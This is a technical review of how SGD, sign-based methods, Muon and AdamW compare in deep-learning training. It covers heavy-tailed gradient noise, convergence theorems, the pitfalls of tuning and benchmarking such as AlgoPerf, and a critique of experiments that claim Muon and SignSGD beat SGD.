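The standard class limits the variance of the noise by the same σ² at every set of weights. Zhang notes that this assumption fails even on convex quadratics. Suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses w²/2 and 3w²/2. Their gradients are w and 3w, so the true gradient is 2w and the noise is +w or −w. The noise's standard deviation is 1 at w = 1 and 100 at w = 100. A weaker condition, affine variance, lets the variance grow in proportion to the squared gradient. In this example the variance is always a quarter of the squared gradient, so it is zero at the minimum, whereas a fixed σ² would have to be at least the largest variance during the run.

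Another objection concerns rare, enormous gradients. If the chance that the noise exceeds x falls only as x^(−1.5), the average of the squared noise is infinite. For such heavy-tailed noise, theorists assume only that the average of |noise|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise less when p is smaller. A batch a thousand times larger shrinks the noise about 32-fold if p = 2, but only about tenfold if p = 1.5.

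Studies from 2019 and 2020 reported heavy-tailed gradient noise in language models and more concentrated noise in image classifiers. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, repeated the measurement while training nanoGPT on web text. The noise in randomly chosen gradient entries had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The size of the noise also grew roughly linearly with the size of the gradient, both at the start of training and after 4,000 steps, which contradicts any assumption that the noise has a fixed limit. Their noise model therefore includes a term that grows with the gradient.

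However, tails heavier than a Gaussian's do not imply infinite variance. Oowada and Iiduka (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* that drawing batches from a fixed, finite dataset cannot produce infinite variance at any given weights, since the gradient can take only finitely many values. The variance is therefore bounded at each point, but the bound may grow with the dataset. If the tail falls as x^(−1.5), a dataset a thousand times larger typically has about ten times the variance. The assumption of infinite variance is thus strictly false for ordinary training data, but it may describe the risk from outliers better than a true but enormous variance bound σ².

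### Sign methods and AdamW under heavy tails

Heavy tails invalidate the SGD proof because the bound on the expected loss after one step includes the average of ‖g‖². If that average is infinite, so is the bound, at every learning rate. An outlier can flip signs in a SignSGD step but can't make the step huge, and a long enough momentum average corrects the wrong signs.

Yu and colleagues proved that SignSGD with momentum, Muon and Lion all reach a gradient norm of order T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)) after T steps, and that no method can improve the dependence on T. Lion takes the sign of a blend of momentum and the latest gradient. The table applies the theorem to three values of the tail index p, and its last column sets the other constants to one.

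| p | Gradient norm after T steps | Cost of halving the target | Gradients in the momentum average when T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many steps | 100 |
| 1.5 | T^(−1/5) | 32 times | 250 |
| 1.2 | T^(−1/8) | 256 times | 1,000 |

Heavier-tailed gradient noise slows sign methods down. It also lengthens the momentum average that the theorem requires, which is always far longer than the usual β = 0.9 gives. If the noise grows with the gradient, the theorem also requires large batches. When the growing part of each example's noise can be as large as the gradient, the required batch is 8,192 examples at p = 2 and about 740,000 at p = 1.5.

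Clipped SGD, which shortens gradients above a set length, reaches the same power of T as sign methods, but in the ℓ2 norm. Sign methods are therefore not the only ones that tolerate outliers. They differ in having guarantees in the ℓ1 and nuclear norms, and the advantage of those norms again depends on how curvature and noise are spread.

Yu and colleagues present their theory as a justification for the advantage of sign methods over AdamW, but they prove no lower bound for AdamW. Four months later, the same group wrote in *Open Problem* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) that nobody knew whether AdamW could match the sign methods' rate. Sign methods have therefore not yet been proved faster than AdamW under heavy tails.

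A single outlier gradient could make AdamW fail. Suppose one gradient entry is usually 1, and Adam runs with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. An outlier of −1,000 reverses the momentum for 44 steps in both Adam and SignSGD. SignSGD then resumes full steps, but Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, still includes the outlier's square. Adam's updates are only about 3% of their normal size 100 steps after the outlier, and they need almost 6,000 steps to recover to half. Adam can therefore barely move while the gradient stays large.

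Yu and colleagues used this mechanism to construct a loss on which AdamW's gradient stays larger than the sign methods' rate allows, though the construction covers only certain learning rates and long averages. They also proved that Adam with β₁ = β₂ matches the sign methods if each gradient entry is weighted in proportion to Adam's step on it. This measure gives little weight to the entries on which Adam has almost stopped.

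Later guarantees for Adam do not settle the comparison. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) takes a proof technique that converts online learning results into guarantees for non-convex losses and extends it to heavy-tailed noise. Oowada and Iiduka proved a rate for unmodified Adam that worsens as p falls. Their proof covers infinite variance only under an assumption that lets the gradient change faster over short distances than ordinary smoothness does. If p = 1.5 and the gradient changes at most in proportion to the square root of the distance, their bound on the gradient norm falls as T^(−1/10), ignoring logarithms. This is slower than the T^(−1/5) rate for the sign methods, but it is an upper bound for a different class of problems, so it does not show that Adam is slower.

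Yu and colleagues' training experiment gives limited support to the theory. Over 10,000 steps, Lion was 1.07 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon was 1.32 times as fast. Lion and Muon have the same power of T in the theorem, so it can explain the difference between them only through constants, which the experiment did not measure. The learning rates came from earlier work instead of a new search for each optimiser, and Lion's 7% lead could easily depend on that choice. Controlled full-batch experiments are also evidence that noise is not the main reason for Adam's lead over SGD.

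### From a measured constant to a learning rate

Even when an assumption holds, its constant is of little help in choosing a learning rate if it describes a part of the loss surface that training never reaches. For the image classifier whose sharpness peaked at 2,227.6, the rule η = 1/L gives a learning rate of about 0.00045. Training would then take about 33,000 steps, a hundred times as many as at 0.16. The rate of 0.16 is almost exactly 1/6.3, the inverse of the sharpness at the start, so a measured curvature did predict a good learning rate here, though it was not the constant that the theorem requires.

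Updating the sharpness measurement during training doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues compared a fixed learning rate η, equal to the inverse of the initial sharpness, with a rule that resets η at every step to the inverse of the current sharpness. The adaptive rule lowered the loss at every step, as the theory guarantees, but was much slower because the rising sharpness kept reducing η. The fixed rate allowed longer steps, although the loss occasionally increased.

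The learning rate in the SGD formula with noise, η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), is less sensitive to L because it is proportional to 1/√L rather than 1/L. Replacing L = 6.3 with L = 2,227.6 lowers it 19-fold instead of 354-fold. But when the noise is heavy-tailed, the estimate of σ² may depend on a handful of outliers.

An earlier theory erred in the opposite direction: its learning rates were too high. It models SGD near a minimum as random motion in a bowl, with the same Gaussian noise everywhere, and gives the learning rate at which SGD best samples from a probability distribution over plausible weights. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that the formula gave about 4 for two networks, whereas 0.1 would be usual in practice. The formula is for sampling, not fast training, so the mismatch doesn't test a convergence rate, but it shows how wrong a formula can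 be when its assumptions about noise and curvature fail.

Models with false assumptions have also led to correct predictions. The bowl model wrongly implies that gradient descent diverges above a sharpness of 2/η, but it gives the level at which the sharpness of real networks stops rising. Shulgin's NanoGPT experiments confirmed his prediction that Muon needs a smaller learning rate when the matrix sign is computed less precisely. A practitioner can use this prediction without knowing L, because it gives only the direction in which to change the learning rate.

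## How training comparisons are run and what makes them unfair

Researchers find learning rates by trial and error, so when they compare two optimisers, they compare the best run they found for each. The result depends on how they searched as well as on the two update rules.

### Five choices behind a result

Before a comparison, researchers have to choose a unit of time or computation, a criterion for when training is finished, a workload (a network and its dataset), a number of random seeds and a tuning budget. Any of these choices can change which optimiser wins.

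Researchers can compare optimisers over the same number of steps, the same number of training examples or tokens, or the same wall-clock time. Comparing by steps is fair only if both optimisers use the same batch size. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained two small language models and two small image classifiers with Muon and AdamW on a single GPU, and compared the loss on held-out data, averaged over the run. With the same amount of data, Muon was 3% and 4% better on the language models and 17% and 22% better on the image classifiers. With the same running time, Muon was still better on the classifiers, but AdamW was 7% and 3% better on the language models.

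Muon lost that lead because its update took 56–70% of the training time, and it processed data at only 34–47% of AdamW's speed. Jordan's figure of under 3% added running time can still be right, since computing a matrix sign takes the same time at any batch size, and Akhtar and colleagues used batches of only 4,096 tokens for the language models. With larger batches or faster code, the ranking by running time could change again.

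Training comparisons measure either the loss after a fixed budget or the time needed to reach a set loss. Loss curves flatten towards the end of training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in time. Suppose AdamW reaches a loss of 3.00 after 9,000 steps and 2.99 after 10,000. Another optimiser that reaches 2.99 after 9,000 steps is only 0.01 better at that point, but it needs 10% fewer steps to reach 2.99.

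A seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end at slightly different losses. The tuning budget is the number and range of settings that the researchers try for each optimiser. The invented losses below show how much the result of a comparison can depend on the tuning budget.

| Learning rate | A, 10,000 steps | B, 10,000 steps | A, 40,000 steps | B, 40,000 steps |
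|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.30 | 3.60 | 2.98 | 3.20 |
| 0.001 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| 0.003 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.80 | 2.95 |
| 0.03 | 4.60 | 3.30 | 4.50 | 3.10 |

Researchers who tried only the first three learning rates, with runs of 10,000 steps, would put A ahead, 3.20 to 3.25. But B's best rate is the largest of those three, which suggests that B would do better at higher rates. With all five rates, B leads, 3.15 to 3.20. In runs of 40,000 steps, A leads again, 2.90 to 2.95. Each gap is 0.05, so if two seeds typically differ by that much, a single run per entry cannot settle any of the three comparisons.

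### How tuning changed earlier rankings

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam gave worse validation accuracy than SGD on every network they trained. They tuned only the learning rate and its decay, leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults. *DeepOBS* (2019), an early suite of test problems for optimisers, tuned only the learning rate of each method and found no single best method.

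In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues tuned every setting of each optimiser, with tens to hundreds of trials per workload. Adam and its relatives never did worse than SGD, with or without momentum. Choi and colleagues concluded that the range of settings searched may be the most important factor behind the rankings in earlier studies.

Adam can imitate SGDM, which explains their result. Most people never change the constant 10⁻⁸ that Adam adds to √v̂. If the constant is 1,000, √v̂ hardly matters, so Adam divides every entry by about the same number. For the gradient (10, 0.1, 0.1), Adam's first step with this constant and a learning rate of 10 changes the weights by −0.099, −0.001 and −0.001, almost exactly as SGD does at a learning rate of 0.01. A thorough enough search over Adam's settings therefore includes runs that match the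 best SGDM run. Some published recipes use constants up to eight orders of magnitude away from the default.

The argument does not help someone who can run only five trials, because a more general optimiser has more settings to search. It also gives no ranking of Muon against SGD, because no setting turns a matrix sign back into the gradient.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) proposed counting the hyperparameter search as part of the computation an optimiser needs, and plotted each optimiser's performance against the size of the search. According to Wen, Hall and colleagues in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the larger study *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) found that the best optimiser depends on the problem and that unequal tuning can account for most claimed speedups.

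### AlgoPerf

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that fixes most of these choices in advance. A submission is a complete training procedure, including its settings or the ranges to search for them. The organisers run it on fixed hardware and measure the wall-clock time until each network reaches a target result on validation data. A submission that doesn't reach the target within the time limit gets no credit for that network.

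There are two tuning tracks. In the external track of the first competition, the organisers drew five settings from the submission's own ranges and kept the fastest run. They did this in five studies with different seeds and took the median. In the self-tuning track, the submission gets no outside help with tuning, and any time it uses to try out settings counts as training time.

The organisers combine results across workloads by computing the share of workloads on which a submission comes within a given factor of the fastest time, then averaging this share over factors from one up to a limit. With a limit of four, a submission that is 10% slower than the fastest on every workload scores about 0.97. A submission that is fastest on half the workloads and fails the rest scores 0.5.

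*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first competition, which had 18 submissions and took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs. Distributed Shampoo, which rescales the gradient of each weight matrix with matrices built from past gradients, won the external track. On average it trained about 28% faster than the baseline, NAdamW (a version of AdamW with a different form of momentum), but it was the fastest submission on only two of the eight workloads. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights instead of lowering the learning rate, won the self-tuning track. It was about 8% faster than that track's baseline, which no other self-tuning entry beat.

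Average speedups are calculated as if a submission that missed a target had reached it at the time limit, which makes unreliable methods look better than they are. One submission earned a valid time on only four of the eight workloads and still ranked third by average speedup. Training time also depends on the code, not only the algorithm. The organisers found that the same network could differ in speed by up to 60% between the software frameworks JAX and PyTorch until they adopted newer PyTorch features.

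*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reported a new self-tuning round with nine workloads, including a language model. Each of the 13 submissions had to use the same settings for all nine. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, scoring 0.57 and reaching six targets. Muon came sixth, scoring 0.42 and reaching four.

The submission that came second was labelled AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW with an extra, slower momentum average. It phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the runs were designed for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A different submission that really used the slow average came twelfth.

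Another Muon submission, with different settings and slower code, scored only 0.28 and came tenth. Changing one difference at a time showed that the settings accounted for about 0.11 of the 0.14 gap between the two. Muon's rank also depended on the targets, and the better submission rose from sixth to first when the organisers made every target 12% easier.

They then tried 100 settings of several optimisers on all nine workloads. The table gives a speed score, which is the time limit divided by the time to reach the target, averaged over the workloads. For runs that missed the target, they extrapolated the time needed to reach it.

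| Optimiser | Best single setting for all workloads | Best setting for each workload |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon is about 31% ahead of NAdamW if the user tunes it for each workload and slightly behind if one setting has to serve for all of them. The single-setting result is closer to what the theorems that rank Muon above SGD compare, because they also fix one setting for a whole class of problems. Muon's slight loss to NAdamW doesn't contradict those theorems, because they compare it with SGD.

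### Claimed speedups on language models

AlgoPerf's workloads are small compared with commercial language models, and inventors usually test new optimisers on language models. Wen and colleagues collected the speedups over AdamW that earlier papers had claimed, most of them twofold. They then trained their own language models, with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and counted the tokens each optimiser needed to reach a given loss.

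For models of up to about 500 million parameters, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept the change if the final loss fell by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens. If Muon reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, Muon's speedup is 1.3.

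| Optimiser | Speedup in earlier papers | Speedup found by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP (runs Adam in rotated coordinates) | 1.4 | about 1.3, falling to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, falling to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS (AdamW with extra noise reduction) | 2 | under 1.2 on average |
| Sophia (uses estimates of curvature) | 2 | no significant speedup below 500 million parameters |

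Weak baselines explain much of the difference between claimed and measured speedups. Many of the earlier papers copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a much larger model. Wen and colleagues found that, for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. An inventor who tuned a new method but kept the recipe for AdamW could have reported a twofold speedup for a method that was no better. SOAP's claimed speedup came closest to the measured one, and its inventors had tuned the baseline separately.

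Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, found the same effect for a change to Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the new one appeared to save a third of the computation, a speedup of 1.52. Both versions needed much less weight decay than the shared setting, which hurt the old version more. After Xin tuned each one, the speedup was 1.03. This small gain was probably real, since the new version did better with all four seeds.

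Careful comparisons can still disagree. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU hours. AdEMAMix and MARS did best on their largest models, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, but also to learning rates. In Wen and colleagues' models with 520 million parameters, the best rates were between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues had carried over rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models.

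It is still uncertain whether Muon keeps its lead at commercial scale. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, though this is a long extrapolation from 1.2 billion parameters. By contrast, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active for each token, after one trillion to three trillion training tokens.

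Hundreds of trial runs would be too expensive at that scale, so Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimisers by scaling Muon's update until its typical entry was as large as AdamW's. This makes the steps equally long, but the same step length need not suit both methods. They also used the same weight decay, 0.1, for every optimiser. In the 72-billion comparison, the Muon run gradually increased its batch size to twice that of the AdamW run, which had no such increase. On later tests, Muon scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0 on average) and lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The large-scale evidence therefore comes from lightly tuned comparisons, unlike the carefully tuned ones on small models.

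### Recurring faults

If the best learning rate is the highest one tried, the search stopped too early. Choi and colleagues checked that every best value lay inside its range, and reran some searches when it didn't. Even careful studies can make this mistake. Xin found that the share of the new weight decay's advantage that remained after tuning grew from 10% to 21% as models got larger. But for the largest model, both fitted optima lay outside the range tried, so a wider search could change the trend.

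Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials is fairer than tuning one and leaving the other at its defaults, but it can still favour one method. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimiser, then estimated how much worse the result would have been with fewer. With one setting drawn at random, the loss was on average 13.7% above the best for Muon and 7.5% above it for AdamW. With ten, the figures were 0.7% and 0.1%, so a small budget penalises Muon more. Methods can also differ in how many settings they have to tune. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) forces Adam's two averaging constants to be equal, so that Adam and SGDM each have two settings to tune, and reports that this worsens Adam's performance somewhat at very small batch sizes.

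Researchers often copy the rule for raising and lowering the learning rate from a codebase built around AdamW. Semenov and colleagues found that most optimisers, including AdamW, did best with a smooth cosine-shaped decay, but the basic version of Muon usually did best with a constant rate followed by a short decay. Lion overtook AdamW when it had a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. When they trained a model with 583 million parameters using settings from a popular codebase, SOAP beat AdamW. The ranking reversed after they lowered the final learning rate, raised the weight decay and removed an extra penalty from the loss.

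A long run stopped halfway can't replace a short run in a comparison, because its learning rate has not yet decayed. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during the decay.

A comparison that uses only one seed can be decided by chance. In the first AlgoPerf competition, three submissions reached the target for one image classifier in at least one of the five studies and narrowly missed it in others, so a single study could have counted any of them as a success or a failure. Tuning adds another problem, because the best of many runs is partly the luckiest. If every run of two identical optimisers has the same expected loss, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, the best of ten runs will be about 0.015 below the average and the best of a hundred about 0.025 below it. The optimiser given a hundred runs will therefore look 0.01 better than the one given ten. Akhtar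 and colleagues avoided this by choosing the settings with one seed and rerunning the chosen ones with five new seeds.

Muon usually updates only some of a network's weights, and AdamW updates the rest. Muon updated 27% and 42% of the weights in the two language models of Akhtar and colleagues, and 98% in their image classifiers. Khona and colleagues found that some convolution weights trained better with AdamW, so they used it for those. A Muon run therefore usually has two learning rates, one for each group of weights, and Wen and colleagues improved Muon's results by tuning them separately. If the AdamW baseline has a single learning rate for all weights, some of Muon's lead may come from the second learning rate rather than from the matrix sign. A fair control would let AdamW use two learning rates as well.

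## Whether the predicted advantage appears in training runs

Both 2026 separation papers present training runs as confirmation of their theorems. The proven advantage of SignSGD and Muon over SGD is largest when gradient noise is concentrated in a few entries or directions (large χ). The runs compare an image classifier, whose noise is fairly even, with language models, whose noise is concentrated.

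### SignSGD against SGD

Tao, Yu and Zhang trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They also trained two language models, nanoGPT with 124 million weights and a model of Meta's LLaMA design with 130 million, on C4, a large collection of web text. The language models trained for 20,000 steps, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step. Every optimiser ran without momentum, and the table gives means over three seeds.

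| Network | Measure | SGD | SignSGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | training loss | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-20 | test accuracy | 90.2% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| nanoGPT | training loss | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.61 |
| nanoGPT | next-token accuracy | 14.3% | 30.2% | 35.0% |
| LLaMA | training loss | 6.74 | 4.38 | 3.53 |
| LLaMA | next-token accuracy | 16.5% | 32.1% | 35.9% |

On ResNet-20, SignSGD's training loss was almost twice SGD's, a difference many times larger than the variation between seeds. On the language models, SGD came last by a wide margin. Its validation loss of 6.84 on nanoGPT is equivalent to a uniform guess among about 930 candidates for the next token, compared with about 100 for SignSGD and 39 for Muon.

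To measure the noise, the researchers froze the weights at five points in a run, computed 10,000 batch gradients at each point and took the standard deviation of each gradient entry. Under SGD, both language models had a higher χ than ResNet-20 at all five points, and LLaMA had the highest. An earlier version of the paper reports the density φ, which is the reciprocal of χ. On ResNet-20, φ settled at about 0.7, so χ was about 1.4. On nanoGPT, φ fell from about 0.3 to 0.03 before the middle of the run, so χ rose from about 3 to 33.

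SignSGD therefore beat SGD where χ was large and not where it was small, in line with the theorem. The ResNet-20 result fits the theorem less well, because SGD clearly reached the lower training loss. With even noise, SignSGD and SGD have the same worst-case noise term and SignSGD has the better noiseless term, so the theorem gives no reason to expect SGD to do better. The theorem concerns the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on the hardest loss in a class, so the result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the theorem can be wrong about which optimiser does better on a real network.

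### Muon against SGDM

Tao and colleagues gave both Muon and SGDM momentum of 0.9 and added a LLaMA model with 1.34 billion weights. On ResNet-20, Muon was ahead for the first 80 of 160 epochs. SGDM caught up after the learning rate dropped at epoch 80, and both finished at about 91.5% test accuracy. Muon finished far ahead on all three language models. After one billion tokens, the largest model had a validation loss of 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with SGDM, equivalent to perplexities of about 25 and 503.

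The researchers then computed χ separately for each weight matrix except the embeddings and output layers. In the theorem, the ratio of SGDM's noise term to Muon's is mχ for each matrix, where m is the matrix's smaller dimension.

| Network | m | Largest χ | Range of mχ | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16 to 64 | 1.82 | 16 to 116 | tie |
| nanoGPT | 768 | over 15 | 768 to over 11,500 | Muon far ahead |
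| LLaMA, 130 million | 768 | nearly 30 | 768 to about 23,000 | Muon far ahead |
| LLaMA, 1.34 billion | 2,048 | over 70 | 2,048 to over 143,000 | Muon far ahead |

The high values of χ came mainly from the query, key and value projections, the matrices a Transformer uses to decide which earlier tokens matter for the current one. In the matrices that carry the results of attention and of the feed-forward layers back to the rest of the network, χ was only about 1 to 3.

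Tao and colleagues also measured the noise in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. The median χ of its query-key-value matrices was 16.4 halfway through training and 17.3 at the end. The estimates look reliable, since those from two separate sets of 128 batch gradients agreed within 10% for 118 of the 128 matrices at the first checkpoint and for all of them at the second. The researchers did not train a model of this size with either optimiser, so these measurements show that concentrated noise persists at that scale but give no evidence about which optimiser is faster there.

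### The tie on ResNet-20

Tao and colleagues' theorem gives Muon an advantage of a factor of m even when χ is exactly 1, and they list this among their main improvements on the SignSGD paper. Yet they say the ratio mχ predicts the tie on ResNet-20 because χ is close to 1. The factor is at least 16 on ResNet-20, so if this advantage carried over to training, Muon would reach in at most ten epochs what takes SGDM 160.

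The tie fits the older theorem for SignSGD better, because the noise terms in that theorem differ only by χ. It also fits an analysis of associative-memory models by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in which Muon has a speedup when the noise is uneven but not when it is even. Tao and colleagues cite that analysis as consistent with their own result.

The tie on ResNet-20 may be consistent with the theorem once the hidden constants are included. With the constants in the proofs, Muon is guaranteed to beat SGD only if mχ exceeds about 24,000, or about 78 in very long runs. Most ResNet-20 layers are below 78. But the two smaller language models are below 24,000, so with that threshold the theorem would not have predicted Muon's large lead on them either.

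Muon's early lead on ResNet-20 is better evidence for the theorem. The learning rate was constant for the first 80 epochs, as the theorem assumes, and Muon was ahead throughout. The lead vanished once the rate fell, so Muon would have helped only a practitioner who stopped training early.

### The learning rates for SGD

In both papers, the best learning rate for SGD on the smaller language models was the highest one tried. Tao, Yu and Zhang tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and chose 0.01 for SGD and 0.0001 for SignSGD, both at the edge of the range. Tao and colleagues tried five rates from 0.0001 to 0.01. SGDM did best at 0.01, while Muon did best at 0.001, in the middle of the range.

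Other researchers have found much higher learning rates for SGD on similar tasks. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), Glentis, Li and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 130 million weights on C4, almost the same task, and settled on 0.5 for SGDM, 50 times the highest rate in the grid. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) compares SGD and SignSGD without momentum on a small text corpus. In one experiment, the best rates were about 0.178 for SGD and 0.00178 for SignSGD, both about 18 times the rates that Tao, Yu and Zhang used, although the model was much smaller and the learning rate stayed constant.

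A learning rate of 0.01 may be too low to train these models. Glentis and colleagues found that, during training, a layer's weights were typically 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as its gradient in the ℓ2 norm. A cosine schedule that peaks at 0.01 averages about 0.005, so the learning rates of 20,000 steps add up to about 100. If the gradient is a thousandth as long as the weights, the whole run can move the weights by at most a tenth of their length, even if every step points the same way. If it is a hundred-thousandth as long, the limit is a thousandth. Glentis and colleagues used batches about four times as large, which makes gradients smaller, but allowing for this would only about double the limits.

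The effective learning rate in the Muon paper depends on the momentum convention. Tao and colleagues define momentum as an average, but the standard SGD code in PyTorch leaves out the factor 1 − β, which makes the steps ten times longer at β = 0.9. If their training code used this form, a learning rate of 0.01 would be equivalent to 0.1 under their definition, which is still a fifth of the rate that Glentis and colleagues chose. The SignSGD paper avoids this ambiguity because its runs had no momentum.

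For the model with 1.34 billion weights, Tao and colleagues list a single peak learning rate of 0.001 and don't report a search. That was the best rate for Muon on the smaller models, but only a tenth of the best rate for SGDM. If SGDM also ran at 0.001, its learning rates over the 7,630 steps added up to only about 4, compared with 100 in the smaller runs. They report that Muon's lead grew with model size, as did χ, but a lower rate and a shorter run would also have widened Muon's lead over SGDM.

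A better search would probably not reverse the ranking. Even at a learning rate of 0.5, SGDM ended with a loss more than 60% above Adam's in the runs of Glentis and colleagues, although the gap becomes far smaller once gradient clipping allows higher rates. But the size of the original gap is weak evidence about the theorems, because a validation loss of 6.22 or 6.84 mostly shows that SGD had barely trained the model.

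Variation between random seeds is a smaller concern. The Muon paper uses one seed, but in the SignSGD paper the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.05 for every language-model loss, and the gaps in loss were 2 or 3. One seed is weaker evidence for the tie on ResNet-20, where a real accuracy difference of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily go unnoticed.

### The weights that Muon leaves to Adam

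When Tao and colleagues trained language models with Muon, they used Adam for the embeddings, the output layer and all non-matrix parameters, as is usual. They describe no such split for SGDM, so it presumably updated every weight. If so, the experiment compares a combination of Muon and Adam with SGDM alone.

Adam trains a sizeable share of the weights. These models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score the next token, and it has a row for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. With 768 columns, that is 38.6 million weights, about 31% of nanoGPT. In the largest LLaMA model the share is about 8%. SGD also has particular trouble with the scoring matrix, because the gradients there are very uneven across tokens.

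The theorem covers none of this, because it compares optimisers on a single matrix that Muon updates. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from using Adam on the token matrix. A fair control would also use Adam, with its own learning rate, for the same weights in the SGDM run, so that the comparison between Muon and SGDM covers only the remaining matrices. The comparison between SignSGD and SGD is cleaner because each rule can update every weight, and SignSGD's lead was still more than 2.

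### Separating χ from everything else

An image classifier and a language model differ in much more than χ. ResNet-20 sorts photographs into ten equally common classes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, some thousands of times more common than others. ResNet-20 has convolutions, matrices with 16 to 64 rows and a learning rate that drops in one step, whereas the language models have attention, matrices with 768 or 2,048 rows and a rate that falls smoothly. Any of these differences could slow SGD down, and some could also concentrate the noise. Under the theorem, the larger m in the language models could also explain the result. The language models are so similar that each adds little independent evidence. The runs are consistent with the theorems, but they could have come out the same way if χ had no effect.

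The noise also depends on the optimiser. Tao, Yu and Zhang found that, after initialisation, χ was higher under SGD than under SignSGD or Muon at every checkpoint of both language models. They also found that χ in the query-key-value matrices was high at all depths under SGDM, but under Muon it was high mainly in the early layers and fell to between 1 and 3 in the deeper ones. A high χ may therefore be partly a symptom of SGD's poor progress. The theorems, however, assume limits on the noise that are fixed before training, and Tao and colleagues do not explain how training shapes those limits, which they leave to future work.

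*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* separates the architecture from the data by training Transformers on language, images, graphs and genomic data, and it tunes SGD's learning rate and momentum together for each batch size. However, χ still changes along with everything else in the data.

The SignSGD paper comes closest to a controlled test. It uses a toy problem like that of Bernstein and colleagues, a bowl-shaped loss with 100 weights and noise of standard deviation 100 in the first gradient entry only. There χ is 100, and SignSGD again did better than SGD. Tao, Yu and Zhang did not run the matching case with even noise, in which a standard deviation of 10 in every entry would give the same total variance but a χ of 1. By the theorem, SGD's lower bound would stay the same and the number of gradients SignSGD needs would rise a hundredfold.

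The same idea would work on a real network. Researchers could train ResNet-20 with batches large enough to make the natural gradient noise small, then add artificial noise to the gradient of each weight matrix. The table shows three ways to spread noise with a total variance of 64 across a matrix with 64 rows.

| Added noise | χ | SGDM's noise term | Muon's noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| strength 1 in 64 directions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
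| strength 4 in 4 directions | 16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| strength 8 in 1 direction | 64 | 1 | 1/64 |

The last two columns give the worst-case number of gradient evaluations relative to the first row. Network, data, schedule and total noise would be the same in every row. Both optimisers would need a new learning-rate search for each row, over a range wide enough that the best value is not at its edge, along with several seeds and the same treatment of the output layer. If χ is the cause, Muon should need fewer gradient evaluations to reach a given loss as the noise becomes more concentrated, while SGDM's number should stay about the same.

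The direction of the noise would need to vary too. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) analyses a model in which each gradient entry has its own curvature and noise level, both fixed in advance. According to Tao and colleagues, it shows that sign-based updates speed up convergence when the noise is uneven and lines up with the curvature. Two noise patterns with the same χ could therefore have different effects, depending on whether the noise falls on steep or flat directions.

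Researchers could partly test whether χ matters within a single language model, because χ differs so much between its matrices. They could use Muon only for the query-key-value matrices in one run and only for the low-χ matrices in another, with SGDM on the rest. If χ matters, Muon should help more in the first run, although the two groups of matrices also have different roles in the network, which could explain a difference.

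No independent group appears to have repeated either paper's runs. Tao, Yu and Zhang link to their code and say that each of their experiments ran on a single GPU. Adding learning rates of 0.1 and 1 to SGD's grid would take only a few more runs.

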